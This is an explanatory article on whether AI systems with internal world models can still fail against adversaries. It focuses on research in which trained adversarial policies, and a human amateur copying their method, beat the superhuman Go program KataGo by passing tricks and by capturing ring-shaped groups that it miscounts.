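# Can an AI system have a rich internal world model and still fail badly against adversaries?

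## What do "internal world model" and "adversarial failure" mean?

An internal world model is information inside a system about the state of its domain and how that state changes, in a form the system can use. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has one if it steers by a simplified floor plan of the living room. An adversary is an agent or search procedure that chooses its actions or inputs to make a particular system, called the victim, fail. The victim's weights, the numbers set inside a neural network by training, usually stay fixed while the adversary looks for mistakes.

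Board games are useful for studying both world models and adversarial failure, because the state of a game is exact and anyone can check who won. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, contains information about the board, which it was never shown. Whether such cases count for or against "having a world model" depends largely on what the phrase means.

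### Five things that people call a world model

"World model" is a loose term. Quanta Magazine compares a world model to a computational snow globe, a miniature of reality that an AI carries inside it. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) applies the term even to video generators that don't explicitly represent three-dimensional structure. Five meanings matter for systems that play games, and a system can have a world model in some of these senses but not others.

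Programmers can write an exact simulator of a game's rules, code that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. A program can query this simulator to play out imagined futures. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls models that allow this "explicit" and uses "implicit" for predictive structure inside a learned representation or policy, where nobody can run it separately.

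A network can also encode the state of the world in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, gave this idea a precise form. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and φ(w) a simplified description of the world, such as a list of which piece stands on which square. The layer contains a world model if a simple function g, typically a linear one, recovers the description from the activations:

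g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least to a good approximation.

The function has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the board by itself, and its success wouldn't show that the network represents the board. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can recover the description from the raw input, and as emergent only if no equally simple function can recover it from the output.

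A model may encode a state without using it. Suppose half of a layer's activations encode the board, but the later layers use only the other half. The encoded board then has no effect on the output. Encoding a state that the output depends on is therefore a stronger property, which Li and colleagues call causal.

Representing the present state correctly is different from having correct transition rules. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes the state from the dynamics, a function that gives the next state from the present state and an action. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) likewise splits world modelling into encoding the present and extrapolating to the future. A system can fail at encoding, for example by representing two colours identically, but even one that encodes the scene perfectly may predict badly. Li and colleagues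 deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network can satisfy it and still get the rules of its game wrong.

The remaining meaning is correct judgement of what a state is worth, which in a game means who is winning. This concerns how things will turn out under good play, not what is on the board. It can still count as a model of the world, because the rules of a finite game without hidden information completely determine the answer. A player with unlimited time could compute it by following every line to the end. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Any actual program therefore has to estimate, so it can represent the rules perfectly and still misjudge a position badly.

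### The Go that the rest requires

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and each empty point next to the group is a liberty. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board. A group with a single liberty left is in atari.

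An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. The opponent normally cannot play into a one-point eye, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is a living group, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and each of those moves is illegal or suicidal while the other eye stays open. An eye is false if the stones around it are not securely connected, so that the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye to save them. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the usual rule of thumb, which has exceptions: an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it.

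When two groups without two eyes enclose each other, the players race to capture, and liberties largely decide who wins the race. The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring computer programs use, each player counts the points their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

Most strong recent Go programs, including KataGo, follow the AlphaZero design, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The design has two main parts, which *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares to a human player's intuition and simulation.

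The intuition comes from a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the expected result. The policy network proposes moves and the value network estimates the chance of winning, though they are usually two branches of one network.

The simulation is a Monte Carlo tree search. The program grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one new position at a time. On each pass it starts at the top and walks downward, at every step picking the move c with the highest score. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo, the score is

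V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beneath that move, P(c) is the probability from the policy network, N(c) is how often the search has already tried the move, and N is the total for all the moves available at that point. The formula favours moves that have turned out well and moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has hardly tried. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, has the network evaluate it, and uses the result to update the averages along the path. After examining a set number of positions, called visits, it generally plays the move that the search tried most often. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for a KataGo network from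 late 2023.

Every position in the search tree is generated from the exact rules, which Silver and colleagues list among the knowledge they supplied. The search therefore cannot include illegal positions. It can go wrong only by exploring the wrong legal positions or evaluating the ones it explores inaccurately.

The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of millions of games. After each game, training shifts the policy towards the search's distribution over moves and the value towards the actual result. Since the search plays better than the bare network, the network has a stronger player to imitate, and a better network makes the search stronger. The opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the network improves.

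Training provides more evidence about which moves to play than about who is winning. Every searched position provides a training target for moves, but a whole game gives the value network only one noisy result, a win or a loss. Wu reduced this problem by training KataGo to also predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, so that a mistake about one region produces a correction for that region. The main training run in Wu's paper comprised 4.2 million games.

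KataGo has to infer very little about the present board. Its input marks each player's stones, the stones with one, two or three liberties, the moves forbidden by the rule against repeating positions, certain forced captures, and areas that are provably safe. If a probe found the board in KataGo's activations, the board would not count as learned by the criteria of Li and colleagues, because it was already in the input. KataGo does have to learn to judge which moves deserve attention and who is going to win.

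### What probes and interventions can show

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can be trained on lists of game moves. It receives each game as a string of symbols, one per move, and learns to predict the next symbol. It is given neither the board nor a simulator, so if it uses a representation of the board, it has built that representation in its activations.

Researchers look for that board with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact, such as the piece on a given square, from the network's activations. High accuracy on new games shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond represents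 nothing. A probe can also pick up incidental correlations. One check is to replace the trained layers with a random function and train the same kind of probe on its output. If that probe is as accurate, the trained network has added little.

Researchers can go further by intervening, which means changing the activations and observing whether the output changes accordingly. The crudest intervention, ablation, switches off some neurons, and its results are hard to interpret because one neuron usually helps encode many things. Finer methods edit the activations so that they encode a different fact, or copy in activations recorded on another input. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when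 they held it at one. So the neuron affected the output, but only one aspect of it.

Millière and Buckner set out three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be capable of being wrong. Probes test only for the information, and interventions test whether the network uses it. Neither method rules out that the network mixes a world model with shortcuts. Li and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility open whenever their equation holds only approximately. They also allow for local world models, which work for some states of the world but not others.

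Probe accuracy and intervention success rates are also limited as evidence of how a system will fare against adversaries, because they are averages over a sample of games. If a probe reads 99% of squares correctly, that figure doesn't show which squares it misreads, or in which positions.

The two kinds of system compare as follows.

| Meaning of "world model" | KataGo | Transformer trained on move lists |
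|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator of the rules | Programmers supply it and the search runs on it | None |
| State encoded in the activations | The board is already in the input | The network has to build it; probes test for it |
| Encoded state that the output depends on | The network computes its outputs from the supplied board | Interventions test for it |
| Correct transition rules | Exact in the search | The network has to learn them from examples |
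| Correct judgement of what a state is worth | Learned from self-play | Not a training target |

KataGo's search cannot get the rules wrong, so its errors are errors of judgement. A transformer trained on move lists, however, can make illegal moves. The demanding standard for such a model is soundness, which means that the next move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

### Average case and worst case

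Let e(s) be the size of a system's error in state s, such as the gap between its estimated and true chances of winning. Average-case performance depends on the expected value of e(s) over some distribution D of states, such as the positions that arise in ordinary games. Worst-case robustness depends on the largest e(s) over the set R of states that an adversary can bring about. In a board game, R is smaller than the set of all legal positions because the victim chooses half the moves.

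The average counts each state in proportion to how often it occurs, and an adversary changes how often states occur. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake in one of every million positions it meets in normal play. If it faces 200 positions in a game, it loses about one game in 5,000 this way, which is too few to notice in its rating. If an opponent finds a sequence of moves that leads the program to one of those positions, the same sequence will tend to work again because the program's weights are fixed. The opponent can then win nearly every game, even though the program's average error over ordinary positions has not changed.

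If the victim's value network rates a lost position as won, the search sends more visits towards that position, and the program plays into it instead of steering away. Search gives some protection, and Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many evaluations lets individual errors cancel out. But errors cancel only when some are too high and others too low. If the network makes the same mistake about every position in a whole region of the game, the average over that region is just as wrong, until the search gets deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

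*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a case of this. The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZero, whose policy network alone won every test game of Go against two established programs, and then trained a second player purely to beat it. The exploiter learned to keep playing until the board was almost full and then pass. AlphaZero passed as well, which ended the game, and it lost on the count, though its value network had predicted a certain win. In one case a longer search lowered the estimate to 0.23, close to the truth, but AlphaZero still passed because the early overestimate had already led the search to visit that move so many times. The trick relied on computer scoring. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game, so this is a good example of steering even though it is a weak example of bad Go. The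 researchers' best guess was that the network had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how to evaluate them. By the end of training, such boards were out-of-distribution, meaning they were unlike the data the network was then learning from.

In theory, self-play should prevent this. Idealised versions converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, and in a purely competitive two-player game an opponent cannot exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. But real self-play stops after finitely many games, and it trains on positions that arise when a player faces a copy of itself. It tends to remove the weaknesses that show up in those games, while providing little training on positions that neither copy tries to reach.

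### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of a player's worst case, called exploitability. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. A best response to a player is the strategy that does as well as possible against that player. Exploitability is how much more than the minimax value an opponent can win by playing a best response. When a program plays both seats, the usual formula averages this amount over the two.

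In rock-paper-scissors, for example, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the minimax value is zero. Somebody who always plays rock loses a point every round to somebody who always plays paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is one. Choosing at random with equal chances has an exploitability of zero. Yet the random player only breaks even on average against "always rock", so two players can look equal head to head even when one is much more exploitable.

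Tests against ordinary opponents, even excellent ones, can therefore miss most of what a player could lose to an adversary. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game, Timbers and colleagues matched a player trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method against a near-perfect one. The near-perfect player won only 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that acted at random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses exploitability, on the grounds that evaluation against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

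Nobody can compute an exact best response to a Go system, because that requires a pass through the entire game tree. Researchers instead train an adversary and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on how much the best response would win. If the adversary fails, that is only weak evidence that the system is robust, because a better adversary may exist.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure for games that end in a win or loss. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) makes the same comparison and notes that the alternative, measuring results against a pool of opponents, depends heavily on who is in the pool. Measuring how hard the losing line is to find is more informative.

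Tseng and colleagues based their working definitions of robustness on that question. A Go program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation, and high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play. A program could be robust in one of these senses but not in another.

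A system can lose simply because its opponent is the better player, so a loss alone doesn't show an adversarial failure. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a circle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. Researchers call such an adversary's way of playing an adversarial policy. It is trained against one victim and wins by provoking that victim's mistakes.

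## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained two programs that beat KataGo in almost every game, although a novice can beat either program. They attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a settled rating at the time. Training that network took at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They estimate that it played like a weak professional without any search, passed the best humans at about 128 search visits per move, and was more than 600 rating points above them at 512. KataGo's developers have kept training it since, and the win rates below are for networks from 2022 and early 2023.

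### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary places a stone or passes on its turn, like any player. Its only privilege is query access, which means it can give the victim's network any position and read the output, but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an open-source Go program has at least this much access to it.

The victim's weights stay fixed throughout, which makes the learning problem much simpler. Timbers and colleagues point out that when one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem for the other. The victim is part of the environment, and the optimal policy in that environment is a best response to the victim.

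Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training procedure by replacing self-play with games between the adversary and the victim. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim.

The attack also changes the tree search. An AlphaZero-style program normally uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when it plays a copy of itself. An adversary that searched this way would plan against itself instead of the victim, and would tend to discard any trap that works only because the victim replies badly. So whenever the search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it samples a reply from the victim's policy network. On the adversary's own turns, it uses the ordinary scoring formula. This method models a victim that plays without search, so it underestimates one that searches.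 A more exact version runs the victim's entire search at each of the victim's turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search, so it was practical only in limited tests.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. An attacker with only query access can't copy KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes the adversary more likely to find a weakness in KataGo than to become a slightly better version of it. But a random player loses almost every game, so at first the adversary can't learn from wins and losses. It can still learn something from lost games because it also trains on KataGo's extra targets, such as which player will own each point.

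The researchers trained each adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the researchers could begin with a weak early network and switch to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. The more successful of the two adversaries played eleven networks without search. The researchers then raised the last network's search in steps, from 2 visits to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate at each step.

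The adversary's network uses about a fiftieth as much computation per evaluation as the victim's, and its search uses only 600 visits per move. The researchers judged the attack by how much compute it took to train the adversary, as well as by its win rate. Otherwise, training KataGo for longer and beating the old version would have counted as an attack.

### Winning by passing

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, plays a few stones inside KataGo's area and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

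The adversary wins because computer Go scoring gives an empty region to a player only if all the stones around it are that player's colour. The adversary's few stray stones therefore leave most of KataGo's area belonging to neither player, while the adversary's own corner counts in full.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed in 247 of them and lost all 247. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's far smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore score such boards, but the researchers conjecture that they were very different from anything in KataGo's self-play.

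An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training and playing without search, had a weakness that even a random player could exploit. It lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random until KataGo passed at a point where a second pass would end the game and win it for the opponent.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since two humans would agree that the stray stones were dead and give KataGo the game. Wang and colleagues reply that they used rules KataGo had trained on and switched off its optional features for human-style play. Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no inherent notion of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. These replies show that KataGo failed at its own task. But the attack is little evidence of how well KataGo judges positions in the middle of a game, and it stopped working once KataGo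 searched with as few as 32 visits per move.

The researchers blocked the attack with a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was provably its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched KataGo, which remained about as strong as the original in normal play.

The patch introduced a new weakness. In a position called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. Another adversary, trained starting from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched one.

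### Winning by capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, again starting from random weights. This adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a ring. KataGo's network greatly overestimates the safety of such groups, apparently because it miscounts liberties when a group links back to itself.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
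|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo without the rule | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo without the rule | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against KataGo without the rule show that the patch did not cause the weakness. They also go well beyond the first announcement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the workshop version of the work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo at "near-superhuman" strength.

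Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That is a lot for an attack, but an earlier checkpoint, which had used only 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with 56.6 million for KataGo. Most of the computation went to the later victims, which searched many positions before every move.

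A Go expert on the team analysed one game in detail. KataGo plays Black, with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White.

- **Opening.** White's first moves are poor. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **The bait.** At move 20, White starts a tactic that leaves it with a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the group is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black.
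- **The ring.** Black's stones close around the small group and connect to each other on the far side, which makes them a single group in the shape of a ring. From move 74, White uses its "dead" stones to help surround the ring, and over more than 100 moves it builds an encirclement. KataGo does not respond to many of these moves, perhaps because Black looks so strong in that area.
- **The last chance.** Until White's move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The expert judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and move 189 makes escape impossible.
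- **The capture.** White takes the ring. The game goes on for 109 moves after move 189, but Black can no longer make up the loss.

In games like this one, KataGo's value network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

In the sample games in *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the non-profit research group behind much of this work, most of the adversary's wins and all of its losses are by more than 100 points. The adversary either captures the ring or has given away most of the board for nothing. The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with moves that it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

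At about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that didn't use search by surrounding large groups of all shapes, amid a clutter of stones in atari. KataGo would run out of liberties, sometimes by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep its groups connected. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It began to win consistently against KataGo with 4,096 visits only once it had learned, towards 500 million steps, to make rings that were doomed several moves before the capture.

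An early KataGo network, one of the weakest in the curriculum, became harder to beat as the attack developed. Much like human beginners, it made many defensive moves even when it was far ahead, including unnecessary ones. Some of these moves happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture. The stronger networks made fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which is normally good Go, and lost more often.

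### How a novice fits in

Tony Wang, one of the researchers, is a novice at Go. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the ring-capturing adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team also put the ring-capturing adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where the public could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level.

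The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Winning is therefore not transitive here, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle, because each player has a single rating and the predicted result depends only on the difference between two ratings. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits was over 600 points above the best human. Adding the two leads would put a 17-kyu player more than 1,200 points above the best human.

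Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that such circles become less common in games like Go as skill increases. That may still be true among players who are all trying to play well, but the adversary isn't one of them, since nearly everything it has learned concerns a single opponent.

The games against people were an imperfect test because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other KataGo checkpoints.

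### Other programs, and a human without a computer

The same mismatch handicapped the adversary when the researchers tried it on two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are low, but Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of the time.

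The low win rates probably understate how widespread the weakness is. Wu, who created KataGo, manually gave test positions to three independent programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary did worse against other programs mainly because it had trained only against KataGo, although the programs' different styles may also make rings easier or harder to set up.

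Better evidence of transfer comes from Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team who analysed the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur. He learned the method from the game records and then played without computer assistance. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

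Pelrine then gave the same program 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins, and won each time. A human professional who received nine stones would win almost every game against any opponent. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art.

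His game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows how a human can carry out the method. By move 36 he had placed the inner group in the upper right. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 the ring could not escape and KataGo resigned. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout for the capture to decide the game.

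Pelrine applied the adversary's idea to new positions and to programs with different weights, which shows that the adversary had found a general plan, simple enough to describe in a few sentences. It had not just found an arbitrary arrangement of stones, comparable to the patterns of pixels that can make image classifiers fail but that no human would notice or could reproduce.

Go players already knew of other weaknesses in such programs. For example, networks often misread ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo's developers fixed this by including how each ladder would turn out in the network's input. People had used KataGo for training and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited rings before their adversary did.

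### An AlphaZero replica and two meaningless stones

Timbers and colleagues had separately developed much the same method to train an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero. They also used the victim's policy inside the exploiter's search and gave the victim more search as training went on. The exploiter won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% with AlphaZero using 800 visits.

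That victim's strength is uncertain because it was a private replica that had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of indirect comparisons with other programs, with results ranging from about the 300th-best human player to slightly superhuman. KataGo at 4,096 visits is clearly superhuman, and outsiders can download it and repeat the attack.

Gleave and colleagues argue that two teams' success against two different programs is strong evidence of an intrinsic weakness in the AlphaZero approach. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs lose to the same plan, which is evidence that they share the specific weakness of misjudging rings.

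Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked Go programs by altering positions from real games instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning. They used KataGo with 800 visits as the judge, and counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1. They then looked for cases where the program chose a good move in the original position but a losing one in the altered position.

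In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at the bottom edge, and KataGo finds the move with 50 visits. After the researchers add one stone in a far corner and another on the edge, KataGo saves four black stones instead and lets the white group live. The attack worked on more than half of 19 games even when KataGo used 50 visits, and amateur players could confirm most of the mistakes.

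This is weaker evidence about adversaries, because nobody had to reach those positions by playing against the program. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to steer the program into them. Wang and colleagues add that anyone who could place the opponent's stones could win more simply by making the opponent resign.

They also object that the altered positions are unrealistic inputs. KataGo's network sees the most recent moves as well as the board, and here the record implies that KataGo itself has just played a pointless stone. Lan and colleagues themselves found that the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of adding a single stone fell from 84% to 58%. So part of what they measured was sensitivity to an unusual move history, though 58% is still a high failure rate.

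Lan and colleagues countered that the passing adversary still loses to KataGo under realistic judging, so finding an opponent that could really steer KataGo into a blunder remained an open problem. The ring-capturing adversary solved that problem. It starts from an empty board and wins by an ordinary capture, which counts under any rules.

### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

After Pelrine's wins, a writer on the forum LessWrong announced in an essay that Go had been "un-solved". Readers pointed out that a game is technically "solved" only when someone has worked out perfect play, which no one had done for Go. The writer then changed the essay's title to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

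The new title was also contentious. In the comments below the essay, one critic said that the credit belonged largely to a machine, since humans were executing a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found using a lot of compute. Another participant compared this to ordinary chess preparation, where a player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of his favourite opening and beats him with it has still won. The comparison is persuasive in Pelrine's case, because he had to understand the plan and adapt it during the game.

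The same attack might expose weaknesses in any human expert, but nobody can test this. It would require stopping a professional from learning, querying them millions of times and training an opponent on their replies. The participant who raised the chess comparison guessed, plausibly, that such an opponent would find a weakness, but that only another top player could exploit it. A human who lost a huge group to the same trick in game after game would also start to watch for it, whereas a program with fixed weights keeps losing in the same way.

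People close to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, uses the phrase "typically superhuman". Wu says strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Wu's wording is more exact, because KataGo's average-case strength is not in dispute. Large rings in real danger are so rare in ordinary games that one in a professional game tends to make the Go news. KataGo's rating therefore did not show that a strong amateur could give the program a nine-stone handicap and win.

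## What does the Go program misunderstand about ring-shaped groups?

When KataGo loses a ring-shaped group, the error must lie in what its network infers from the board, such as how many liberties a large group has, whether its eyes are real, and whether it will survive. The rules and the position are both correct, because KataGo's search generates every future board from exact rules and its network receives the real board as input.

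### What the programmers supply and what the network must learn

The network learns to judge groups partly by predicting ownership. For every point on the board, it outputs a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move will own that point at the end. KataGo doesn't use these predictions to choose moves, but when Wu removed them, along with similar predictions of the score, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The network learns all of this from self-play games, so it gets almost no correction on types of group that hardly ever appear in them.

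Programmers can also compute a fact with ordinary code and add it to the network's input. Wang and colleagues describe several weaknesses of Go programs that KataGo's developers countered by hand. One is that the programs misread ladders, whose outcome can depend on a stone across the board that the ladder reaches only after dozens of moves. Networks without KataGo's ladder input misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits.

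Networks also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to run out of liberties. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a thread on a Go forum, a player describes a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% without detecting the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Raising the search to 10,000 visits didn't help. Leela Zero's input contains only the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it is, whereas KataGo's input also marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties.

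A third weakness was in an opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which requires unusual moves at particular moments. Wu (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, estimated that up to 30% of games between some pairs of programs might enter this opening, with one side consistently playing into its own blind spot. KataGo's developers added many of the opening's variations to the program's training.

Wu's original KataGo paper already includes the liberty and ladder inputs, although Wang and colleagues present these measures as remedies for known blind spots. Wu also compares them to inputs in earlier programs. Without them and a few other Go-specific aids, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. That figure measures average play, so it is of little use in identifying which rare mistakes the inputs prevent.

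The network's inputs mark only groups with one, two or three liberties, so they don't distinguish a group with four liberties from one with fourteen. The program could easily compute the exact number, because the code that applies the rules already has to trace whole groups to find the ones with no liberties left. But the network doesn't receive that number and has to estimate it from the stones.

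### How a liberty count can go wrong

Wu, posting on LessWrong as polytope, proposed an explanation for how that estimate fails. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Training has to learn each of those steps separately.

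The natural way to count liberties in such a network is to pass running totals along the stones of a group. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. In a straight row of three stones, the end stones have three liberties each and the middle one has two. Adding the totals from both ends to the middle stone's two gives 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which is correct. The method also works on groups with branches, because each branch's total is added only once and no total can return to the stone where it started.

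Adding up each stone's liberties gives too high a total when a group bends. Three stones in an L shape also add up to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, but the empty point inside the bend touches two of the stones and is counted twice, so the group has only 7 liberties. Wu's version of the method therefore subtracts a penalty when a group borders the same empty point from several sides.

On a ring, a total can travel all the way round and return to its starting point. The following small example illustrates the arithmetic. Take eight stones around one empty point:

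- The group has 13 liberties, 12 around the outside and one in the centre.
- Each of the eight stones touches two empty points, so adding up the stones' own counts gives 16. The centre touches four stones and enters the sum four times.
- With a penalty of three for the centre, the total after one lap is 13, which is correct.
- But nothing marks where the lap began. If the totals keep circulating, every further lap adds another 16, before any penalty, and the apparent count rises to 32, then 48.

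The penalty corrects for points that several stones share. It cannot stop the network from counting the same stones again.

Wu doesn't think KataGo misjudges small rings around a one-point eye, because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to recognise them whole. Errors should start with rings too large for a few layers to cover. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks, most with two convolutions each, so information can travel roughly 80 steps, enough to go round a ring of 30 stones more than twice. Some blocks also compute averages and maximums over the whole board, but a board-wide average cannot show which liberties belong to which group.

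An exact method would keep a record of the points it had already counted. Programmers who write code to explore a network of connected points know the problem well, because code without such a record works on branching structures and fails on loops. Keeping the record takes up more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method is right in more than 99.9% of them and training has little reason to replace it. (Readers of his posts went on to argue about whether this counts against the idea that all good learners converge on the same natural concepts.)

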